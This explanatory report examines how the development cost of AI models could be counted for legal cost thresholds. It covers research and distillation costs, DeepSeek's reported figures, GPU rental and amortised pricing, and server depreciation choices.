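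A company's research bill includes work on other products and on models years away, so dividing it by the cost of the final runs does not give the cost of a model. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the total compute used to develop an individual model, including experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, was 1.2 to 4 times the compute used in the final run, with a median of 2.2.

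The estimated range for the ratio of total development compute to final-run compute is based on only a few cases. The smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, added at least 14% to the compute of the main run, and the true figure was almost certainly higher because this excludes failures and other experiments. For BLOOM, an open model from a large research collaboration, about 63% of the compute went to smaller models, which implies a multiplier of about 2.7. The developers of Meta's OPT-175B put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. An estimate for all of Meta's AI computing suggested that experiments used half as much compute as training, though "training" included some retraining and tuning. The upper limit of 4 was based on a judgement that a developer might need several large experiments before the final run. All of this evidence predates the recent growth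 in reinforcement learning, so the range may be too low for current models.

The invented developer's multiplier of 2.5 is well inside that range. The range also gives an idea of how many more models a $100 million threshold would cover if a legislature changed the definition from the final run to all development compute. A model would cross the threshold once its final run cost $83 million at a multiplier of 1.2, $45 million at 2.2, or $25 million at 4.

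GPT-4's development cost depends on which activities count. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware and energy for its final run cost $40 million, with the price of the chips spread over time. They estimated the hardware for its whole development at $90 million, and adding staff takes the total well past $100 million.

Pharmaceutical economists have argued for decades over the same kind of boundary. *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) estimated that companies spent about $1.4 billion in cash per approved new drug. That figure includes the cost of failures, and only about one in eight drugs that entered human trials won approval. Adding the cost of capital, the return investors could have earned elsewhere while their money was tied up, raised the estimate to about $2.6 billion.

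The cost of capital matters less for an AI model, because development takes a year or two rather than more than a decade. If the invented developer spent its $360 million evenly over the year and its investors expected a 10% return, the cost of capital would add about $18 million. Including experiments, failures and post-training adds $216 million.

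## Charging for prior research, earlier models and outside resources

The $360 million figure for the invented developer's model includes every experiment the developer ran that year, but some of those experiments may also help with later models. Suppose 20 million of the chip-hours, worth $60 million at market rent, went into a method for keeping large runs stable, and the developer uses the method again in its next two models. The $60 million is then a joint cost, because the developer would have had to spend all of it even to make just one of the three models.

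### Four ways to charge for shared research

A cost test can exclude the cost of shared research, charge all of it to the first model, charge all of it to every model that uses it, or divide it among the models according to a rule. The table compares the results, assuming the three models cost $300 million, $75 million and $90 million without the shared research.

| Treatment of the $60 million | First model | Second model | Third model | Sum |
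|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | $300m | $75m | $90m | $465m |
| Charge all to the first model | $360m | $75m | $90m | $525m |
| Charge all to every model | $360m | $135m | $150m | $645m |
| Divide it equally | $320m | $95m | $110m | $525m |

The developer spent $525 million on computing in total. Charging each model the full cost of the research counts that cost three times and overstates the total by $120 million. This doesn't matter if a legal threshold applies to each model separately, but it would distort a test that adds up the costs of a developer's models.

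Leaving prior research out of a model's development cost is the easiest rule to apply, and the original RAISE Act did so by counting only final training runs. This rule also treats a developer that invented a method the same as those that copied it.

Charging the first model requires no forecast of later ones, but it makes coverage depend on the order of development. The $75 million model stays below a $100 million threshold if it comes second, but it would have cost $135 million and crossed the threshold if the developer had made it first.

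If every model is charged the full amount, the order of the models no longer matters. Each total then approximates what the model would have cost a developer starting from nothing, which is useful if cost is a stand-in for capability. However, the charges accumulate, so after several years of research even a company's smallest model could be above the threshold.

Dividing the cost avoids both double counting and this build-up, but the developer must know how many models will share it. If six models eventually use the method, each one's share falls from $20 million to $10 million, and the third model's total falls to exactly $100 million, which no longer exceeds the threshold. A law could avoid such revisions by fixing the shares in advance, for example by charging a third of the cost to each of the first three models. The choice of three would be arbitrary, but developers could calculate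 their totals on time.

Casper and colleagues' first principle comes closest to the full charge, but they accept that basic research is a grey area because companies never keep their research projects completely separate. To address this, they propose an itemised report in which the developer explains what it counted.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives one of the most widely quoted costs for an AI model, and that figure excludes prior research. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, said the model performed comparably to leading American ones.

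| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and assumed the $2 rental price. The total is therefore the market rent of the computing and may differ from what DeepSeek paid.

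The number of chip-hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict a similar number, about 2.5 million, for a model of this size. Its cost estimate, $2.9 million, is lower by a factor of almost two, mainly because it assumed cheaper computing.

DeepSeek said that its total covers only the official training of V3 and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see how much difference it makes. In one such experiment, DeepSeek trained two 229-billion-parameter models to compare ways of balancing work within the model. Training each one took about 2% as many operations as V3's pre-training, judging by the amount of data and the number of parameters in use. The report gives no total for the excluded work.

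DeepSeek had already validated two of V3's main designs in its previous model, V2. One of them, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a model needs while it is running. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that developing it took a team several months and also used chip time. The other, DeepSeekMoE, uses only part of the model for each piece of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company kept DeepSeekMoE for its next generation but introduced a new attention mechanism. A rule that divides research costs between models would have required DeepSeek to predict this in 2024.

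### Two models that inherit from each other

One model's cost can be hard to separate from another's, as with R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek built R1 on V3-Base, the version of V3 before post-training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the cost of the additional training at $294,000, for 147,000 chip-hours at the same $2 price. That figure includes R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, but not V3-Base or the preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

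DeepSeek also generated reasoning examples for V3's post-training with what it called "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model", and used an older model, V2.5, for other kinds of examples. It later reused some of V3's post-training data for R1 and had V3 judge some of the answers.

Charging each model the full cost of the other is impossible. If V is the cost of V3 and R is the cost of R1, both in millions of dollars, then:

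V = 5.576 + R

R = 0.294 + V

Substituting the second equation into the first gives V = 5.87 + V, which has no solution. A developer can avoid this circularity by listing separate pieces of work instead of finished models, and counting each piece only once in each model's total. If the internal R1 model cost about as much as the published one, V3 and R1 each come to $5.87 million. Adding those two totals would still count the same work twice.

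Casper and colleagues used V3 to illustrate what they call the distillation loophole, because the widely quoted figure for its cost left out the training of R1. But on DeepSeek's numbers, including R1 adds only about 5% to the cost of V3. The figure also left out research, which is probably a much larger omission.

Published figures for other models can cover even less. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists V3's $5.576 million in the same column as $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1. The MiniMax figure covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning on an existing model, so the two are not comparable.

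### Estimates of DeepSeek's wider spending

Patel and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which include the H800. From this they estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history. They put its total capital spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating the clusters at $944 million. *DeepSeek Debates*, OODA Loop's summary of the same analysis, gives about $1.3 billion for the servers.

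These estimates help in judging the company's resources, but they do not measure V3's cost. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed it, and the two used them for trading and serving customers as well as for research. V3's 2.788 million chip-hours are about 0.6% of what 50,000 chips could supply in a year. V3's development cost, including research, therefore lies between $5.6 million and the cost of the whole fleet, and the public figures do not narrow that range much.

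The published design of V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, allows a rough estimate of its pre-training cost. The model uses 49 billion parameters at a time and trained on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3. That implies about three times as many operations, which would have cost about $16 million at V3's speed and rental price.

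The prices DeepSeek charges are a poor guide to development cost, because a developer can set prices to win customers, whatever the model cost to create. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reported an off-peak price of 60 cents per million output tokens for a newer model.

### Charging a student for its teacher

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose the invented developer uses its $360 million model as the teacher for a smaller one, and training the student takes $20 million of compute. The student costs $20 million if none of the teacher's cost is charged to it, $110 million if four such students share that cost equally, and $380 million if it is charged in full.

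The middle figure depends heavily on how many models share the $360 million. The developer also sells the teacher as a product, so the teacher could reasonably be assigned a share. Dividing the $360 million among five models instead of four reduces each student's total to $92 million, which puts all four students below a $100 million threshold. Adding a fifth student would have the same effect.

The case for charging a teacher model's full cost is stronger when the teacher has no other use. For V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and distilled them into a single model. If it made the specialists only for that purpose, their cost is a direct cost of the final model. Counting only the last round of training would omit most of the work that produced the specialists' skills.

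The two existing sets of guidelines for counting compute differ on whether to include teacher models. According to Casper and colleagues, the European Commission's draft counted them, while the Frontier Model Forum's approach allowed developers to leave them out.

The range widens further when the models come from several companies. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1 or its forerunners, to fine-tune six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) estimated in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that the last step for the largest of these, based on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, probably cost less than $1,000. Including all the related research at Meta and DeepSeek would bring the total closer to $1 billion.

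The lower estimate looks too low. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. At a typical training speed of 4×10^14 operations per second, that takes roughly 2,500 to 3,800 chip-hours, or $5,000 to $7,500 at $2 per chip-hour. The upper estimate charges one small model for research that also benefited many other models. Even so, the example shows how much the choice of boundary can change the total.

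Appenzeller and Perault, writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, oppose cost thresholds. They argue that counting a teacher model's cost toward a distilled model could push a startup over a threshold meant for large companies, when distillation ought to make it easier for startups to compete. They also ask what Developer A has spent if it puts $10 million into fine-tuning a model that cost Developer B $40 million to pre-train. The answer is $10 million plus anything it paid Developer B if the threshold is meant to measure Developer A's resources, but $50 million is the better figure if cost is a proxy for the model's capability.

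### The fine-tuning and distillation clauses

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both set a lower threshold for some models that developers had built from already covered models, instead of adding the earlier model's cost to the new model's.

According to AGORA's text of SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model created another covered model if it took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million at cloud prices. At the hypothetical developer's speed, 3×10^25 operations take 10.4 million chip-hours, which cost $31 million at $3.00 per chip-hour. Any fine-tuning by this developer that met the compute condition would therefore also have met the cost condition, unless the rental price fell below 96 cents per chip-hour.

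The clause did not cover most distillation, because the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a covered model, or of a derivative of one, by exposing it to more data. A student model with new weights of its own was covered only if it met the bill's main test. The hypothetical developer's $20 million student, trained with about 1.9×10^25 operations, would have fallen well short of that test.

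New York's original RAISE Act set a $5 million threshold for models distilled from a frontier model, which would have covered the $20 million student. An earlier version had no minimum for distilled models, so a model that an employee distilled from a frontier model for a few hundred dollars would also have counted as a frontier model. The Act's distillation clause required the teacher to be a frontier model under the Act's main test, so a student distilled from another student might not have been covered, however much it had inherited indirectly from a frontier model.

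A developer's duties also depended on its total spending, so a rival that had trained only one $20 million student from the same teacher would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer.

Lower thresholds have a practical advantage over a charge for the teacher, because the student's developer only needs to know whether the teacher was above the main threshold, not exactly what it cost. That is easy for a company distilling its own model, but a customer buying answers from a competitor's closed model may have to guess.

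### Open resources and a developer's own releases

Under Casper and colleagues' second principle, a developer's total includes the costs it incurs through its own activities, purchases and partnerships, but not the cost of producing open resources that it gets for free. If a startup downloads an open model and spends $20 million improving it, its total is $20 million. If it also pays $3 million for answers from a closed model, the total is $23 million.

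They support the exemption because records of how people made open models and datasets are often inconsistent, so a startup might have no reliable cost to add. They also argue that open resources give everyone a minimum level of capability without any effort, and that the startup's spending shows what it added to that minimum.

With the exemption, development cost measures spending better than it measures capability. A startup could begin with an open model that cost $360 million and make it more dangerous for $20 million. Casper and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that regulators might want a special rule for open models that have already passed a threshold. They cite SB 1047's lower threshold for fine-tuning as an example.

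They also propose an exception for a developer's own recent releases. Without it, a company could publish a half-finished model, download it again and leave the earlier work out of its total. They suggest counting anything the developer released openly in, for example, the six months before it began work on the new model. Their definition of a developer includes companies in a formal partnership, so two partners could not avoid the rule by having one publish the base model and the other finish it.

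The six-month limit creates another threshold, based on when work on a successor begins. If the invented developer released its $360 million model openly in January and began a $20 million successor in June, the successor's counted cost would be $380 million, but waiting until August would reduce it to $20 million. A longer period would make waiting less attractive, but it would also charge developers for old models that everyone else could use for free.

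DeepSeek released V3's weights openly only weeks before it published R1. Under the exception, V3-Base's cost would count towards R1's, raising R1's total from $294,000 to about $5.9 million. An unrelated company that built the same reasoning model from the same free weights would report only $294,000.

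## Pricing the computing: purchase price, amortised cost or market rent

Once a developer knows which chip-hours count, it has to price them. The invented developer's final run took 48 million chip-hours, and there are three reasonable ways to do this.

| Price | Calculation | Final run |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | The whole cluster | $1 billion |
| Amortised cost | $1.14 of hardware and $0.30 of power and site per chip-hour | $69 million |
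| Market rent | $3.00 per chip-hour | $144 million |

Spreading the $1 billion over five years gives $200 million a year, and dividing that by the 175.2 million chip-hours available in a year gives the $1.14 per chip-hour.

The purchase price shows how much capital a company needs before it can start. That is useful to a legislature that wants to spare startups, but it is a poor measure of one model's cost, because the developer still has the chips when the run ends. Amortised cost estimates how much of the hardware's value the run used up, and it is the only one of the three figures below $100 million. Market rent is what a company with no chips would have paid for the same work. It is also roughly the developer's opportunity cost, the income it gave up by not renting the chips to someone else.

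### How Cottier and colleagues priced 41 models

The most detailed public comparison of these prices is now out of date. In 2024 Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of the final training runs of 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. Each had been among the ten most compute-intensive models at its release. They collected 142 hardware prices, 52 for purchase and 90 for rental.

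One estimate starts with the purchase price of a chip, then multiplies it by about 1.64 to include the server and by 1.23 to include the connections between servers. A cluster therefore costs about $20,000 for each $10,000 chip. This estimate excludes the building, maintenance and interest on loans.

Next they estimated what each chip was still worth when training began:

Start value = purchase price ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

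At this rate a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year and half of it in a little over two years. The amortised cost of a run is the value its chips lose while it lasts:

Amortised cost = start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Dividing by 8,760 converts chip-hours to chip-years. The last number is 0.32 rather than 0.28 because the formula assumes that a chip keeps losing value at its initial rate. This assumption slightly overstates the loss, but it let the researchers work from chip-hours when they did not know how long a run lasted.

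If the hypothetical developer's chips were new when the run began, the formula gives $88 million for hardware, and power and site costs bring the total to $103 million. If the chips had already been available for a year, the total falls to $78 million. For new chips and a run that occupied the whole cluster for 100 days, the exact curve gives a total of $99 million, so the formula's approximation is enough to move this run above a $100 million threshold.

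The study priced electricity separately:

Energy cost = chip-hours × rated power × share of rated power drawn × data-centre overhead × electricity price

The researchers estimated that Nvidia's chips drew 75% of their rated power on average and Google's drew 43%. Cooling and power distribution added 10% to power use in the largest companies' data centres and 25% elsewhere. If an Nvidia chip and its share of the server are rated at 1.4 kilowatts, and one of the largest companies runs them in a data centre that pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about 9 cents per chip-hour. That comes to $4.4 million for the invented developer's final run. The developer's rate of $0.30 per chip-hour is higher because it also includes the cost of the site.

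The cloud formula is the simplest:

Cloud cost = chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour

The difficulty is choosing the price. The researchers chose a price for each model based on its type of chip, the date and the most likely provider, such as Microsoft for OpenAI. They normally used the price for a three-year commitment, even for much shorter runs, because the quotes they requested from cloud providers were negotiable and could be well below the list price.

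For GPT-4, they estimated that the hardware cost $800 million to acquire, 20 times the $40 million for the final training run's energy and amortised hardware. Totals based on cloud prices were about twice as high as amortised costs on average, and the invented developer's totals, $144 million at cloud prices and $69 million amortised, have almost the same ratio. Part of the gap probably comes from the provider's buildings, staff, unused capacity and profit, which rental prices have to cover and the amortised estimates left out. The gap would have been wider at on-demand prices.

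The two methods agreed much better on growth. Amortised costs rose 2.4-fold a year and cloud costs 2.5-fold, so either method can be used to track the trend. But a legal threshold applies to individual models, and the researchers considered cloud prices less reliable for estimating a single model's cost when the developer owned its hardware or had a special deal with a provider.

Individual amortised estimates were also very uncertain. For models trained on GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia sells), the 90% range ran from 0.3 to 4 times the central figure, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. A developer could estimate its costs far more precisely from its own invoices and chip-hour records. The researchers had only two reported costs to check their estimates against. The training log for Meta's OPT-175B implied $1.98 million, closer to the cloud estimate of $1.5 million than to the amortised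 estimate of $0.7 million. The grant for BLOOM implied about $1.2 million for the final run, which was closer to the amortised estimate.

### Depreciating by the pace of hardware progress

Accountants normally spread the price of a chip over its useful life, which each company sets for itself. Cottier and colleagues used one rate for every developer, based on how fast the amount of computing a dollar buys had been growing. They reasoned that chips lose value mainly because better ones come out, long before they wear out. One or two of the 384 chips used to train BLOOM failed each week. Even if none of those could have been repaired, the chips would have lasted 3.7 years on average, and Nvidia's warranty covered defects.

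The choice of depreciation rate has a fairly small effect on the estimates, because a higher rate makes a chip worth less when training starts but also means the run uses up a larger share of its remaining value. Raising the rate from 0.14 to 0.18 increased the estimates by 10% on average, and lowering it to 0.10 reduced them by 15%.

A more serious problem is that old chips have recently held their value much better than the formula implies. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists one-year contract rents for Nvidia's H100 at $2.70 to $3.40 per hour in the first half of 2023 and $2.00 to $2.70 in March 2026. The midpoint fell by 23%, compared with the fall of about 60% that the study's depreciation rate would have produced.

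In November 2026, Nvidia told investors that customers were renewing long leases on its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price, according to 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, was already shipping in volume, but there were not enough of the better chips to make the old ones cheap.

If amortised cost means the market value that chips lose during a training run, a developer whose chips gained value during the run would have a negative hardware cost. Spreading the purchase price over a fixed number of years avoids this because it ignores changes in market value, but someone has to choose the number of years.

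### List prices, spot prices and long contracts

Using market rent seems to avoid the need to estimate a chip's useful life, but the same chip can have several market prices on the same day. On-demand customers pay a posted price and can stop at any time. Spot or interruptible capacity is usually cheaper because the provider may take it back. Other customers commit to months or years.

Large developers mostly use long contracts. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes four- and five-year deals in which AI developers reserve clusters that draw 50 megawatts or more. Buyers and sellers negotiate the prices of these deals privately. Posted on-demand prices can stay the same for long periods and then jump, because providers change them only when too many or too few of their chips are in use. The original RAISE Act's average of published prices would therefore have relied mainly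 on on-demand prices, which the largest developers are least likely to pay.

The choice of rental price can decide whether a law applies. In December 2025, the SemiAnalysis composite index price for an H100 was $2.81 per hour, while one-year contracts cost $1.45 to $2.00 per hour. A total of 48 million chip-hours would cost $135 million at the index price, but $70 million to $96 million under contract.

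Longer commitments can be cheaper still. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared data-centre companies' annual revenue per megawatt of capacity across contract lengths. Contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million, recent three-year contracts more than $20 million, and five-year contracts $9.7 million to $18.7 million. Chip type and signing date may account for some of the difference. If the invented developer's $3.00 were a short-term price, its final run would cost $35 million to $67 million under a five-year contract at the same ratios.

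The price of the cheapest five-year contract was also within the range for the cost of building the capacity, which was $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt when spread over five years. This makes sense because a customer that commits for most of a chip's life takes on much of the owner's risk, since it has to keep paying even if rents collapse or it runs out of work for the chips. An on-demand customer pays more per hour partly because it can stop renting when it chooses.

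SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act left open which rental price is the right comparison for a developer that owns its cluster. The developer made a long commitment when it bought the chips, which suggests a long-contract price. But an outsider that wanted to copy the final run would need the chips for only 100 days and would have to pay something closer to the short-term price.

An average price also depends on how the data are selected and weighted. SemiAnalysis takes at most one price per provider each hour, gives the largest cloud companies more weight, rejects implausible jumps and, for the H100, adds survey data on contracts. These choices are sensible for an index, but another firm could choose differently and get a different average. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of H100 transactions with neoclouds,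 companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, was at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53.

### Rental prices in 2026

Rents rose for most of 2026. SemiAnalysis reported that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and its price history lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February. At the end of November, Phillips (2026) wrote in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that rents had risen over the year while the prices customers paid to use AI models had plunged.

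Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost much more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 and the B300 at $10.85 on November 28. SemiAnalysis put the B200 at $3.68 in April. The two B200 figures come from different measures, so the difference may overstate the increase.

| Chip | Date | Measure | Source | Price per chip-hour | 48 million chip-hours |
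|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | October 2025 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis | $1.70 | $82 million |
| H100 | March 2026 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis | $2.35 | $113 million |
| H100 | October 2026 | Neocloud transactions | EconoTimes | $2.74 | $132 million |
| H100 | October 2026 | Median advertised price | EconoTimes | $3.53 | $169 million |
| B200 | April 2026 | Composite index | SemiAnalysis | $3.68 | $177 million |
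| B200 | November 2026 | Implied price | EconoTimes | $9.52 | $457 million |
| B300 | November 2026 | Implied price | EconoTimes | $10.85 | $521 million |

The last column holds the number of chip-hours fixed, although a Blackwell chip would finish the same run in fewer hours than an H100.

By late November there were signs that rents were starting to fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rent from $15.50 to about $11 as Anthropic returned chips. In the week to November 28, however, B300 rents fell by 5.7% while B200 rents rose by 4.7%.

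Such price swings are awkward for a test that fixes the price at the start of training. At one-year contract prices, the same run would have fallen below a $100 million threshold if it had begun in October 2025, and above it if it had begun five months later. Averaging prices over the previous year would reduce this effect, but some of those prices would be out of date.

High rents can also make a cost test redundant alongside a compute test. At $9.52 and the hypothetical developer's speed, $100 million pays for only about 3×10^25 operations. Any model above 10^26 operations would cost well over $100 million, so the cost test would no longer exempt anyone. SB 1047's cost test was meant to exempt startups if cheaper computing let them exceed 10^26 operations.

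Market price data for computing is improving. On December 1, 2026, Platts, S&P Global's energy-pricing business, launched 16 daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). They cover on-demand and interruptible service, priced per chip-hour and per million tokens of output. A regulator could refer to these assessments much as an energy contract refers to a published oil price, but they do not cover the long contracts that large developers sign.

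CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, plans a market in computing futures. In Markets Media's *Compute Becomes Currency of the AI Age*, Carmen Li of the data company Silicon Data says that companies buying the same GPU capacity "can pay wildly different prices". Any single developer would find it hard to influence a futures price, but that price would be for a standard product rather than the developer's own cluster.

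### Chips made for the owner's use

Some chips have no purchase price. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and had never sold any when Cottier and colleagues did their study, though customers could rent some versions through its cloud service. The researchers therefore had to estimate what the chips cost Google.

The researchers made a low and a high estimate of the cost of a TPU. For the fourth version, the low estimate was about $2,200 per chip, based on the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia H100, adjusted for the TPU's speed and date. The high estimate was about $12,100, the price of an Nvidia chip with equivalent performance, which includes Nvidia's profit and design spending. The researchers used the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product), which is about $5,200.

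The low figure leaves out Google's design costs, and the high one includes a profit that Google never paid. The researchers put the cost of Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million, less than GPT-4's, and noted that its hardware cost was relatively low because TPUs are cheaper for Google than other companies' chips. An amortised-cost test would thus favour a developer that makes its own chips. If the hypothetical developer had built an equally fast cluster for $500 million, its final run would have cost $42 million instead of $69 million for the same model.

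Market rent removes this advantage if the same chip can be rented. If nobody outside the company can rent it, a law could use the rent of the nearest commercial chip, adjusted for speed, much as the study did with purchase prices. But manufacturers advertise maximum speeds, and a chip designed around one company's models might come much closer to its maximum than a general-purpose chip would. Adjusting by advertised speed would then make the run look cheaper than it would have been on rented hardware.

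Google's TPUs are less isolated from the market than they were in 2024. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financing company with about $35 billion of debt has bought TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. The arrangement has an actual purchase price and rent, but outsiders cannot easily convert either into a price per chip-hour.

### Suppliers that are also investors

A contract price is good evidence of market price only if buyer and seller are independent, and in AI they often are not. Cape Fear Advisors cites reported accounts in which about half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, one of its investors. Amazon supplies computing to Anthropic and had invested $8 billion in it through convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares). It also agreed to a credit facility that Anthropic can draw on as Amazon delivers the computing.

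An investor that also supplies computing might sell it cheaply in return for a larger stake, or charge a high price knowing that some of the money it invested will come back as revenue. Neither is necessarily improper, and the public filings do not show that either happened. Google's and Amazon's filings report their largest arrangements with Anthropic only as part of bigger totals, so outsiders cannot compare the prices with market rates.

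Credits cause a similar problem. Suppose a rival of the invented developer rents 48 million chip-hours at $3.00 each from a cloud provider that is also one of its shareholders. The rival pays the $144 million bill with $60 million in credits and $84 million in cash. Under the original RAISE Act's phrase "cost incurred to pay for compute", it might have argued that its cost was $84 million. That argument would be weak if the rival had given the provider $60 million worth of shares for the credits, and stronger if the credits were a free promotion, although the computing would be equally useful in both cases.

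Ordinary volume discounts are harder to dismiss, because a developer that negotiates a price of $2.00 spends a third less than one that pays $3.00 for the same computing. A test of the developer's resources should use the lower price, but a test of the model's capability should ignore the discount because it does not make the model weaker.

### The case for a uniform price, and what it hides

Using a single market price for each type of chip would give every developer the same cost figure for the same run on the same hardware at the same time, even if a developer's supplier was also its shareholder. A regulator would need only the chip type, the number of chip-hours and the start date, and could look up the price. This is a strong argument for market prices when a threshold is meant to treat developers alike, and it is probably why the drafters of both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act chose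 cloud prices.

The uniform price does not reflect the advantage of owning chips. With $100 million, the invented developer can pay for about 69 million chip-hours on its own cluster at amortised cost, while a company renting at $3.00 gets 33 million. Part of that advantage appears only because amortised cost leaves out the return investors expect on the $1 billion. At 10% a year, the final run's share of that return is $27 million, which raises its cost from $69 million to about $97 million. The rest of the gap with market rent is real and can grow very large in a shortage. At a rent of $9.52 an hour, the owner of a chip bought for $50,000 would recover its price in less than eight months of continuous rental, after paying for power and site.

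A cluster may also be impossible to rent at the published price. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100 or H200 chips and found that half the providers it asked were sold out. The invented developer would have needed 20,000 chips for 100 days. An order of that size would have pushed up the rent, if any provider could have filled it. The developer's market-rent figure of $144 million is therefore useful for comparing developers, but nobody could have rented the cluster for that amount.

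A regulator could avoid many of the disputes about averages by publishing an official rent for each type of chip, perhaps once a quarter and based on contracts as well as list prices. The cost of a run would then be its chip-hours multiplied by the regulator's rent, so a cost threshold would work much like a compute threshold expressed in dollars.

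## Treating capitalised assets: how long hardware lasts, and whether a trained model is an asset

The invented developer's final run has an amortised cost of $69 million only if its chips last five years. It spreads their price evenly over that time, a method called straight-line depreciation:

Yearly charge = (purchase price − expected resale value) ÷ useful life

The table shows how the cost changes with the chips' useful life if the developer expects to get nothing for them when they are old. Both totals include $0.30 per chip-hour for power and site.

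| Useful life | Hardware cost per chip-hour | Final run | All development computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1.90 | $106 million | $264 million |
| 5 years | $1.14 | $69 million | $173 million |
| 5.5 years | $1.04 | $64 million | $161 million |
| 6 years | $0.95 | $60 million | $150 million |

If a $100 million threshold counts only the final run, the model exceeds it if the hardware's useful life is less than about 3.2 years. If the threshold also counts experiments, failed runs and post-training, the total falls below $100 million only if the useful life is more than ten years.

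A company's managers estimate the useful life of its assets. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, explains that both American and international standards define useful life as the period over which the company itself expects to use the asset. Two companies that buy identical servers on the same day can therefore choose different useful lives if one plans to replace them sooner.

A company that replaces its servers sooner should also expect to sell them for more. If the invented developer planned to sell its cluster for $400 million after three years, it would record depreciation of $200 million a year, the same as with a five-year life and no resale value. Its final run would then cost $69 million instead of $106 million. A regulator that checked only the useful life would miss the effect of the resale value.

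### Server lives in company accounts

Large owners of AI hardware mostly assume a useful life of five to six years. Alphabet's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 give six years as the general figure for servers and network equipment. Amazon uses five years for some of its equipment and six for the rest. Meta uses 5.5 years for most of its servers, and CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, uses six.

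Microsoft gives a useful life of two to six years, according to Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*. Using that range for the invented developer's cluster would put the cost of the final run between $60 million and $151 million. An outsider may therefore be unable to tell from published accounts which side of a threshold a model is on.

Small changes in these useful lives have large effects on profit. The table combines figures from Amazon's and Meta's filings, collected in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* and *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

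| Company and year | Change in useful life | Effect on that year's depreciation | Effect on that year's net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2022 | Servers from 4 to 5 years, networking from 5 to 6 | −$3.6 billion | +$2.8 billion |
| Amazon, 2024 | Servers from 5 to 6 years | −$3.2 billion | +$2.5 billion |
| Amazon, 2025 | Some servers and networking from 6 to 5 years | +$1.4 billion | −$1.0 billion |
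| Meta, 2025 | Most servers and network assets to 5.5 years | −$2.9 billion | +$2.6 billion |

The two changes in 2025 took effect on the same day, but one lengthened the assumed life of hardware and the other, Amazon's, shortened it. In its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, Amazon attributes the shorter lives to faster technological development, particularly in AI.

Choosing a longer useful life for hardware raises a developer's profit and also helps it stay below a threshold by lowering the calculated cost of a model. Cooper argues that managers also have a reason to be realistic, since they will have to explain any later correction to investors. Amazon, for example, recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges on equipment it decided to retire early.

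That correction would probably come too late for a cost threshold. Suppose the invented developer uses a five-year life but scraps its chips after three years. It has to write off the remaining $400 million of the purchase price as a loss, but it has already reported $69 million for the final run. With the actual three-year life, the figure would have been $106 million. Unless the law requires a recalculation, the loss never becomes part of any model's cost.

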